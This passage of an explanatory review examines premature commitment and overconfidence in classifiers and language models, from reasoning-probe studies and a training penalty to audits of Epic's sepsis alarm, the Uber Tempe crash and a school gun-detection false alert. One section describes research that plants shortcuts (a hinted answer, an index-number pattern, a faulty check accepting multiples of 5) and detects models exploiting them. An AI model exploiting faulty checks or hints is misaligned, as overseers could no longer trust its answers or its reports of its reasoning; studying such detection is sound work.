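Only CSQA shows a large difference, and its size depends on how the researchers define premature commitment. When they used rank correlation, 40% of the early CSQA answers contained at least one flaw, compared with 16% of the gradual ones. When they used a weighted sum of the agreement figures, the shares were about 82% and 9%, although more than 87% of the answers fell into the same category under both definitions.

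The difference on CSQA also appears among correct answers, so wrong answers alone don't explain it. With a cut-off of 0.5, 12.5% of early correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 3.7% of gradual ones. On MuSR, 67% of correct answers had at least one flaw in their reasoning.

These counts depend on the accuracy of the model that did the checking, o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1, used as a second checker on CSQA, agreed with it in 84% of cases on whether an answer contained any flaw. Gai and colleagues' example of a contradiction is also unconvincing. The question asks which idea a man named James would *not* like. The model wrote that he would probably favor a "control model" and then answered "manual". At least in the part they quote, the reasoning doesn't contradict the answer, because if James would favor a control model, that is a reason to choose something else.

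The study is also observational at this point. A question that a model doesn't understand may produce both an early guess and poor reasoning, without either causing the other.

### Training a model to settle later

To see whether premature commitment does harm, Gai and colleagues changed how models were trained. Their main test was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524 with (467 + 524) − 55.

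The usual training rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it. In some runs, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to skip the reasoning and write only the equation. When told to explain its reasoning, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles and made 169 reasoning errors. A model that had kept writing out its reasoning solved 98 and made 2 errors.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the training reward. They cut the reasoning at six points, from 0% to 100%, and calculate

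$$\text{penalty} = \eta\,(0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 - 0.1c_4 - 0.3c_5 - 0.5c_6),$$

where $c_k$ is the share of forced answers at cut $k$ that are correct and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the share rises evenly from 0 to 1, the sum in brackets is −0.7, so the model gets a bonus. If the forced answers are correct from the beginning, the sum is 0 and there is no bonus.

| Task and model size | Accuracy, usual training | Accuracy, with the penalty |
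|---|---|---|
| Hard Countdown, 3 billion | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Easy Countdown, 3 billion | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Science questions, 1.7 billion | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Science questions, 4 billion | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Science questions, 8 billion | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard mathematics, 7 billion | 32.2% | 35.1% |

Discouraging early answers explains only part of the large gain on hard Countdown. The formula also gives partial credit when a run passes through the correct answer and then ends in a wrong one. When the researchers applied it only to runs with a correct final answer, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points instead of 42. That gain is still large, and it is the study's best evidence that premature commitment itself does damage.

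The gains were smaller outside Countdown. The researchers report that a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 36.7% to 43.3% on a mathematics competition when it had 64 attempts at each problem. The competition has 30 problems, so the model solved two more.

On easy questions, the formula gives less reward to a model that has the answer at once than to one that works up to it. A model might therefore learn to hold back an answer it already has. Accuracy on easy Countdown problems didn't fall, but an engineer who wants quick labels for simple cases has reason to be careful.

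According to the abstract, the method needs no external labels, but the training compares forced answers with the known correct one. The usual training also needs correct answers, so the method adds no labelling work, but it can't be used for questions whose answers nobody knows. It also needs 60 forced answers for every piece of reasoning, ten at each cut. The study does not show whether the gains would carry over to much larger models. It measured accuracy and reasoning flaws, so it also does not show whether the trained models report better calibrated confidence.

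### When an early answer is a good one

A person can answer "Is 4 + 6 + 2 + 8 even?" before writing anything down, because all four numbers are even. A language model that does the same has settled on its answer early but has not made a mistake.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. The model had to write five lines and give its verdict on the last. After every token, they calculated the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and looked for the point after which the eventual answer stayed ahead with at least 88% confidence. On 96 questions about whether a sum was even, this point came an average of 17 tokens before the verdict, and every verdict was right.

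On 64 questions about which of two sums was larger, the model's answer settled about 31 tokens before it was stated, almost at the start of the response, and 84% of the answers were right. Eight of the wrong answers also settled in advance, but only 19 tokens ahead on average, so in this small group the wrong answers settled later than usual. A rule that treated every early commitment as a warning would have flagged mostly correct answers.

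Zhang, Chen and colleagues count a model as settled only if its answer never changes again, so the point of settling can be found only afterwards. A program monitoring the response as it appears can detect that "yes" has reached 88%, but not whether the answer will later change. The researchers report that calibrated rules using only the text so far can predict the final answer on new questions, but they distinguish these rules from the point they identify in hindsight.

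Answers can change many times when the task is harder. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a 20-billion-parameter model navigate a small maze with a key and a locked door. At each step the model had to choose left, right, up or down, a four-way classification. The researchers forced a choice at nearly 100,000 points in its reasoning.

The model's preferred move changed 6 times on average before it settled, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. The chance that the preference would change by the next check was 13% in the first tenth of the reasoning and 2% in the last tenth. Some changes improved the choice and others made it worse, so stopping at the first clear preference would cause some anticipatory errors but also keep some good moves that the model later abandoned.

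When the model stated its decision explicitly, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens, so the text was a misleading guide to when it decided. The text still influenced the choice. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the forced choice tended to follow the replacement.

### Answers taken from a hint

Early commitment to an answer is more suspicious when the model can't yet have reached it by legitimate means. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, created such cases by giving models three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt for a hard mathematics problem included the correct answer and attributed it to a Stanford professor. In the second, the answer was always the question's index number, and the model learned this in training. In the third, the training program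 accepted any answer divisible by 5 as correct.

An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed only with the hint or the faulty check in place. The researchers then cut the reasoning off after each step and measured confidence in several ways. Confidence in shortcut answers tended to be high from the start, while confidence in answers derived without a shortcut rose gradually.

The table gives the AUC for detecting shortcuts in mathematics (guessing would give 0.5).

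| How the researchers read confidence | Professor's hint | Index number | Divisible by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Model judges whether its answer would pass | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Model states a number | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Concentration of the answer probabilities | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

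The first method fails in the last column because the faulty check leads the model to a wrong answer, so taking the shortcut lowers the probability it gives the correct one. The model's own judgement was no better than guessing in most of these tests, and with the professor's hint, its judgement of whether it would pass was much worse. A language model's statement that it was sure or unsure was therefore a poor guide to how it had reached its answer.

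Repeated sampling did well but was slow, at about 3.8 seconds per answer. The last method, which the researchers propose, took 0.35 seconds. It checks whether the probabilities have concentrated on a few possible answers, and doesn't require the correct answer. It did less well on programming questions, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.77.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues selected difficult mathematics problems, for which an early answer is unlikely to come from solving the problem. In ordinary use a classifier also receives easy cases, and the same test could wrongly flag a quick, correct label as a shortcut. An engineer can tell the two apart by removing the suspected hint and checking whether the label stays the same, as in the experiments with hospital markers on X-rays.

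### When the text outweighs the picture

Language models that accept pictures can also lose track of the evidence while they reason. *The Image Still Has a Say* examined a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on five sets of multiple-choice questions. On average, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of these errors, and later in the rest.

Before any reasoning, the model gave the correct option an average probability of 28.5% and the wrong option 26.8%. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option was ahead, at 28.5% to 26.6%. The model was still wrong when it finished reasoning, so these were not anticipatory errors.

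They weren't clear cases of overconfidence at that stage either, because the favored option had a probability of only 28.5%, a lead of two percentage points. The direction of the change calls for caution too, because the researchers selected answers that ended up wrong. Some of the early leads for the correct option may have been due to chance, and on questions the model got right, the reasoning may have moved the probabilities toward the correct option.

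A further test suggests that the picture still contained useful evidence. The researchers replaced it with a blank, blurred or unrelated picture and measured how much each option's probability changed. By the end of the reasoning, the real picture raised the correct option's probability by 7.4 percentage points and the wrong option's by only 1.5, but the written reasoning outweighed this difference.

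The remedy leaves the reasoning unchanged but makes the model give more weight to relevant parts of the picture when it writes its final answer. Across six models and five sets of questions, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points on average. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the method corrected 7% to 18% of wrong answers, depending on the questions, and made 1% to 3% of right answers wrong.

A model can also answer a question about an X-ray correctly without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) sorts systems by whether they use the X-ray, ignore it or behave inconsistently, and compares their confidence on correct answers that rely on the image with their confidence on correct answers that don't. This matters in a hospital because a model that guesses from the wording of the question may do well on a test and then miss an unusual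 patient's condition. Three radiologists were more accurate than every system in the study on a balanced set of questions.

### Scoring radiology models by confidence

Radiology also provides a large comparison of how confident models are when they are wrong. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name, created by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The test's first version used 50 difficult cases and measured only whether the diagnosis was right.

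Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that radiologists were 83% accurate on these cases, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Gemini 3.0 Pro, released later, reached 51%, which put it three cases ahead of the trainees.

The researchers describe one of GPT-5's errors as premature closure. The patient had appendicitis, but the model jumped to unrelated diagnoses. It went back and forth between two kinds of bowel obstruction, moved to Crohn's disease, and finally settled on an obstruction again. This may be premature closure in the clinical sense, since the model never seriously considered appendicitis. But the text doesn't show that it committed early to a final answer, and the researchers didn't probe the model partway through.

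The second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and requires a confidence rating from 0 to 4 for each diagnosis. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Out of a possible 2,000 points, radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

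Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, close to that of the radiologists, but it didn't lead on this score. It finished more than 200 points behind the radiologists, and much of that gap must come from how it assigned confidence to its answers. The Decoder reports that several leading models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Models trained specifically for medicine and open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered nearly every case and were often wrong.

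The total score combines accuracy with confidence, so it can't show how overconfident a model is. Suppose one model labels 100 cases with full confidence and gets 70 right, while another labels 50, gets 45 right and declines the rest. If each correct label earns 10 points and each wrong one loses 10, both models score 400, even though the first was wrong on 30 patients and the second on 5.

A correct confident answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, so answering confidently raises the expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. That is a low threshold for a diagnosis that nobody will check. A heavier penalty could widen or narrow the gap between radiologists and models, depending on how often each was confidently wrong. The lab has announced a full scientific paper, but for now these results are available only as a summary.

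### Does longer reasoning make confidence more reliable?

Longer reasoning can raise accuracy and worsen calibration at the same time. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time after brief reasoning and reports 65% confidence. After long reasoning, it is right 75% of the time and reports 95% confidence. Its overconfidence has grown from 5 percentage points to 20. A hospital that reviews only labels with confidence below 90% would no longer review any of the model's labels.

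More reasoning is likely to help somewhat. Arithmetic takes several steps, and the Countdown model that kept its reasoning did far better than the one that had learned to skip it. In the maze, Okcu and colleagues estimated the value the model assigned to each outcome and compared its moves with those values. With reasoning, the average loss from choosing an inconsistent move fell from 0.47 to 0.27. But by their estimate, the model's information about its own position became less certain after reasoning, so more certain information about the maze doesn't explain why its choices improved.

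Confidence in the eventual move rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. The preferred move was one of the best available at 77% of all the points checked. The gap between 92% and 77% may not show overconfidence, because the 77% covers all of those points, and accuracy in the last quarter alone may have been higher.

The opposing evidence is weaker. Yesil (2026), in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology*, reports that larger medical models, longer inputs and more computation improve average accuracy but increase the risk of highly confident errors that contradict the evidence. The source is a short item on a health-AI company's website. It combines several changes, so it can't show the effect of longer reasoning alone. The errors in *The Image Still Has a Say* are better documented, but they come from a selected group of wrong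 answers.

Some of the disagreement may come from where researchers measure confidence. Suppose a model examines the same X-ray ten times, each time writing its conclusion just before giving the label. Six runs end in "pneumonia" and four in "normal". The label's token probability will probably be close to 100% in every run, because the model is repeating what it has just written, even though agreement among the runs is only 60%. In the maze, the forced choice at the last point checked matched the final move in every decision, whether or not the move was good.

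Token probabilities at the end of long reasoning mainly measure whether the model will keep its conclusion. Running the model several times from scratch better shows whether it would reach the same conclusion again, though all the runs may rely on the same shortcut. Longer reasoning also differs from taking more readings in Wald's test, because a hospital monitor that waits receives new evidence about the patient, while a model that keeps writing about one X-ray has only the evidence it started with. Further reasoning may identify a detail missed earlier, but if the model keeps restating an early conclusion and becomes more confident each time, it is counting the same evidence repeatedly.

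An engineer can find out how longer reasoning affects a particular classifier's calibration by running the same labelled cases with short and long reasoning and drawing a reliability diagram for each. Confidence has to be measured the same way in both runs, because switching from token probabilities to repeated sampling could change the result more than the extra reasoning does.

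## Evidence from systems in use: audits and incident reports

Experiments can show how a classifier goes wrong, but only records from real use show how often it does and what people do with the wrong labels. An audit can measure error rates by comparing all the labels a classifier gave over some period with what later proved true. An investigation of a single accident or false alarm can trace how one wrong label led to harm. Researchers have repeatedly audited hospital sepsis alarms.

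### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to official figures cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treatment works best when it starts early, but sepsis is hard to recognize then.

Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of American hospitals, sells a program meant to help detect sepsis. The first version of this program, the Epic Sepsis Model, is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm. An alarm is an early label because the patient's record is still growing, although the model continues to update the score afterwards.

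In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, counting an alarm whenever the score reached 6. The counts below come from the published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
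| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The program missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Among patients picked at random, 7% would have had it.

Many of the 843 patients with correct alarms were already getting antibiotics. Only 183 had not received them in time, so the program raised about 38 alarms for each patient it might have helped.

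The program's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis during development. The company identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, which Singh points out they sometimes miss.

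In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that Epic disputed the study. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. It also said the program would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

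The point about the threshold is weak. A score of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The program missed 67% of the cases at that threshold, and a higher one would have missed more. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the program ranks patients. The argument about the 183 patients is stronger, because a hospital might accept 38 alarms to treat one case of a deadly disease sooner. But the audit doesn't show that staff would have acted on those alarms after dozens of false ones.

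### When the alarm follows the doctor

Suppose a patient arrives with a fever. At 2:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the patient's record, and at 2:20 they push the program's score over the threshold and set off its alarm. At 3:00 a blood test shows that an organ is failing, and the record meets the formal definition of sepsis. In an audit that counts from 3:00, the alarm came 40 minutes early, but the doctor had suspected sepsis 20 minutes before it went off.

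An antibiotic order predicts sepsis very well because doctors give the order when they suspect sepsis. But a program meant to detect sepsis before doctors do can use this shortcut feature only once doctors already suspect it and no longer need the warning. Researchers call this problem label leakage.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They looked for the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then evaluated the same program with three different cut-offs.

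| Scores counted | AUC | Precision | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the base rate, so patients with an alarm were no more likely than others to develop sepsis. The program missed 80% of the cases at that stage. Many of these misses fit the definition of an anticipatory error, because the program flagged most of the patients with sepsis by the time they went home, but only after it received information that included the doctors' own response.

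Label leakage explains only part of the drop, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders in their records when clinicians first showed suspicion and 79 when the patients met the definition. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used only vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic data and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's program fell by 0.15. As a rough estimate, more than half of the drop in Epic's program came from earlier and thinner data, and the rest from relying on clinicians' orders.

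The method may also have put the program at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the highest score from each stay. Patients who developed sepsis did so after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and had many more chances to get a high score. That could help explain why the AUC was slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

An alarm that comes after the doctor's order may still be useful, for instance by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the drug sooner. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, describes a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which Epic's warnings led to earlier antibiotics and better outcomes. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. How a hospital uses the alarm may matter as much as the score that triggers it.

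### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021 and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review). The new version combines many small decision trees, and Epic can adjust it to each hospital's past patients. It also uses a newer international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the updated model, though more than 100 health organizations still had the old one. To compare the four health systems fairly, the researchers set each health system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

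| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The new version was much better than the old one, which had a precision between 7% and 14% for the same patients when it caught the same 60% of cases. The new version's AUC also fell by at most 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed suspicion, so it seems to depend far less on the doctors' orders.

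Its scores don't mean the same thing everywhere, however. A score of 20 would set off an alarm in Michigan but not in the other three systems. The program did worst at the two sites that consisted only of large referral hospitals, where patients have more complicated illnesses. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the old version similarly did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

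The developer also recommends that hospitals ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary a great deal. Waiting is a simple remedy for anticipatory errors, but some patients need treatment sooner. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition within the first hour and without a blood count, so they had no reliable score beforehand. At the other sites the share was between 10% and 20%. The researchers left all these patients out of their calculations, so the table shows the program's performance only on the remaining cases.

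The definition of sepsis can also cause errors in the audit. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. Suppose an alarm leads a cautious doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason. The record may then meet the definition, and the alarm counts as correct. If a patient has sepsis but nobody treats it, the alarm counts as false.

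Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They point out that the rate of sepsis didn't change when hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests that its alarms had little effect on how many patients met the definition. But the old version also sent alarms, which could have raised the earlier rate in the same way.

### One patient, hundreds of scores

Each patient counts once in the table above, but a nurse deals with alarms one at a time, and the program recalculates its scores every 15 minutes. The median patient received 93 scores at one referral hospital and 83 at the other. When Wong, Currey and colleagues treated each score above the threshold as a separate warning, it took between 21 and 35 warnings to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

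*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston, using a threshold of 25. The revised program ran silently, so its alarms couldn't influence the doctors.

| | One result per stay | Every hour of every stay |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
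| Precision | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Counting once per stay makes the program look better partly because it treats patients who developed sepsis differently from those who didn't. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours beforehand, so an earlier false alarm didn't count. For the others, they took the highest score from the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Precision depends on how many chances a program has to raise a false alarm, as in the earlier first-alarm calculation.

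The hourly figures may also understate the program's performance. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and comparing patients only with others at the same hour appears to give the program no credit for that pattern. Tuttle and colleagues also used the standard version of the program without adjusting it to their hospitals. These differences may explain why Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they counted every score.

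Many hospitals mute the program for several hours after an alarm to spare their staff repeated alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this and estimate that an eight-hour silence would substantially reduce the number of alarms. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated one, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that false alarms early in a stay suppress the correct ones that would have followed. Muting makes an alarm partly final, like an early classifier's label, because staff won't hear about anything the program detects in the next eight hours.

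Even a correct alarm may come too late. In the Boston hospitals, the median correct alarm came two hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The survey covered only eight cases, none from the Boston hospitals, but it suggests that an alarm two hours before a patient meets the formal definition can come several hours after a doctor would have started antibiotics.

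Similar alarms in emergency departments can also have low precision. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites figures from 5.8% to 54%. None of these figures directly shows whether the programs are overconfident, because Epic's score is not a probability, and a score of 25 doesn't mean a 25% risk. But a busy clinician may treat an alarm as a probable diagnosis when the chance of sepsis is one in seven or less.

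### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* contains a log of the labels the car's software gave her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
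|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
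| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and its predictions depended on the label. It expected a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, and an object labelled "other" to stay where it was. It could correct these assumptions using the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions every time the label changed. After each change it had only one position, and it needed at least two to calculate that the woman was moving sideways across the road.

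The error resembles a version of Wald's sequential test that resets its running total to zero whenever a different category becomes the most likely. Each label may have been a reasonable guess from the latest measurements, but the program kept discarding the evidence that would have revealed the danger.

Even if the software had correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it would not have assigned her a destination. It could still have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously.

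### The braking decision

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did nothing for one second because Uber had programmed a pause called action suppression. The pause was meant to let the software verify the danger and give the operator a chance to take over. Uber added it because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard.

Action suppression was a safeguard against hasty labels. One more second of delay makes almost no difference for a hospital monitor, but a car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres in that time.

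When the pause ended, the software calculated that even its hardest permitted braking could not prevent the crash. Uber had not allowed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but that was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

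The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of which failure mattered most. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's normal limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained, and braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph.

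By this estimate, the one-second pause itself made little difference, because the limits on braking left the software few options by then. The decisive failure came earlier, when the software couldn't predict her path because it kept changing her label and discarding her previous positions. It never settled on a label, so premature commitment was not the problem. The log contains no confidence scores, so it can't show whether the labels were overconfident.

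After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, no longer paused before emergency braking, and could brake to soften a collision. The system could also increase the braking force four times as quickly. With that change alone, braking that began 1.2 seconds before the collision would have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 mph.

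Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But Uber ran this test itself, and because it made all the changes at once, the result doesn't show which of them would have saved her. Uber also told investigators that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms. By then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is limited evidence about faster traffic.

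### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's public schools use a program called Omnilert, which searches images from about 7,000 school cameras for guns. On October 20, 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School who had been eating crisps after football practice. The alert carried a confidence of 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. That figure comes from a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on its claims.

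People reviewed the alert several times before the police arrived. The times and several of the details below also come from the lawsuit.

| Time | Who | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 pm | The program | Flags a possible gun |
| Within seconds | Omnilert's monitoring team | Approves the alert and forwards it |
| Within two minutes | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant | Recognize a bag of crisps and cancel the alert |
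| More than 10 minutes later | The school's principal | Sends the image to the school's police officer |
| 7:21 pm | Police | Send officers to the school |

At least six police cars came. Officers, many of them with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched four teenagers and found no weapon.

The program and Omnilert's reviewer both misidentified the object. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*) that the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student held it made it look like a gun, and that it still looked like one to most people who knew it wasn't. The student, who had seen the image, said it looked like a bag of crisps. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education later concluded that the program had reacted to the movement of the student's hand, not to the bag. Even if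 correct, that conclusion doesn't establish whether a few more seconds of video would have corrected the label, so it is unclear whether this was an anticipatory error.

The decision to send police was a separate failure, because three people had already corrected the label. School officials said the principal didn't know about the cancellation. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, the inspector general found that the principal had received no training on Omnilert and had written in her message that the object might not be a weapon. The inspector general recommended training staff twice a year, sending alerts to fewer people, and using Omnilert's own app, which would make a cancellation harder to miss.

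The superintendent said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the program had done its job, which was to alert people who would then check. That defence depends on how many alerts they have to check. The students' lawyer said in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the county gets 12 false alerts a day. At that rate, each of the 7,000 cameras would produce a false alert only about once every 19 months on average. But if a real gun appeared in front of any one of the cameras once a month and the program always detected it, staff would still receive about 360 false alerts for each correct one.

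The lawsuit cites a similar figure from the inspector general, that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false. If most of those alerts carried a confidence near 90%, the program would be overconfident by about 89 percentage points. The single alert at Kenwood is not enough to establish this, and the 90% may describe only how much a shape resembles a gun, without accounting for how rare guns are in schools. That distinction would not be obvious to a principal who reads "90%" on a screen.

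Omnilert says it designed the program to send anything that could be a gun to a person for review, because missing a real one is the worst outcome. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* describes a survivor's lawsuit alleging that the school was using Omnilert and that it failed to detect the gun. According to the complaint, a spokesman for the schools said the gunman was not close enough to the camera. A higher confidence threshold would reduce false alerts in Baltimore County but make this kind of miss more likely. It might not have prevented the alert at Kenwood, which reportedly had 90% confidence.

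### From a face match to a jail cell

A match by facial-recognition software can also start a chain of decisions. Angela Lipps spent months in jail after one.

Face-search programs rank the photographs in a database by similarity, but even a close match can be weak evidence of identity. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and police use it to search 10 million photographs. They should expect about ten matches with innocent people. If the culprit also matches, each of the 11 people has about a 9% chance of being the culprit, if nothing else distinguishes them. If the culprit isn't in the database, every match is wrong, however high its similarity score.

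The program's match can put someone in jail only if police treat it as grounds for an arrest and other officials keep the person in custody. At each step, somebody could look for evidence that doesn't depend on the photograph, such as phone or bank records that show where the person was. Having a second person only compare the same two faces is a much weaker check, because people who look alike to the program may also look alike to a human reviewer.

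### What audits and incident reports can establish

An audit's results depend on what the auditors count as an error. The old sepsis program had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.47 at the same hospital, depending on which scores Kamran and colleagues included. An audit of records also reveals little about why staff missed a particular patient, or whether a nurse saw the alarm and ignored it.

Investigators can answer that kind of question in an incident report, but they choose their cases because something went wrong. The Tempe log shows that a car's software can miss a person's movement when it keeps changing the person's label, but not how often the software relabelled people and still avoided them. The NTSB also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car. These counts don't give an accident rate without the distance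 driven.

The Baltimore inspector general's figure for false alerts is closer to an audit because it covers all the county's alerts, not just the one at Kenwood. The figure gives the program's precision but not the share of guns it missed, because a gun that neither the cameras nor the staff notice leaves no record. A school could estimate that share by having police officers carry replica guns past its cameras when the building is empty.

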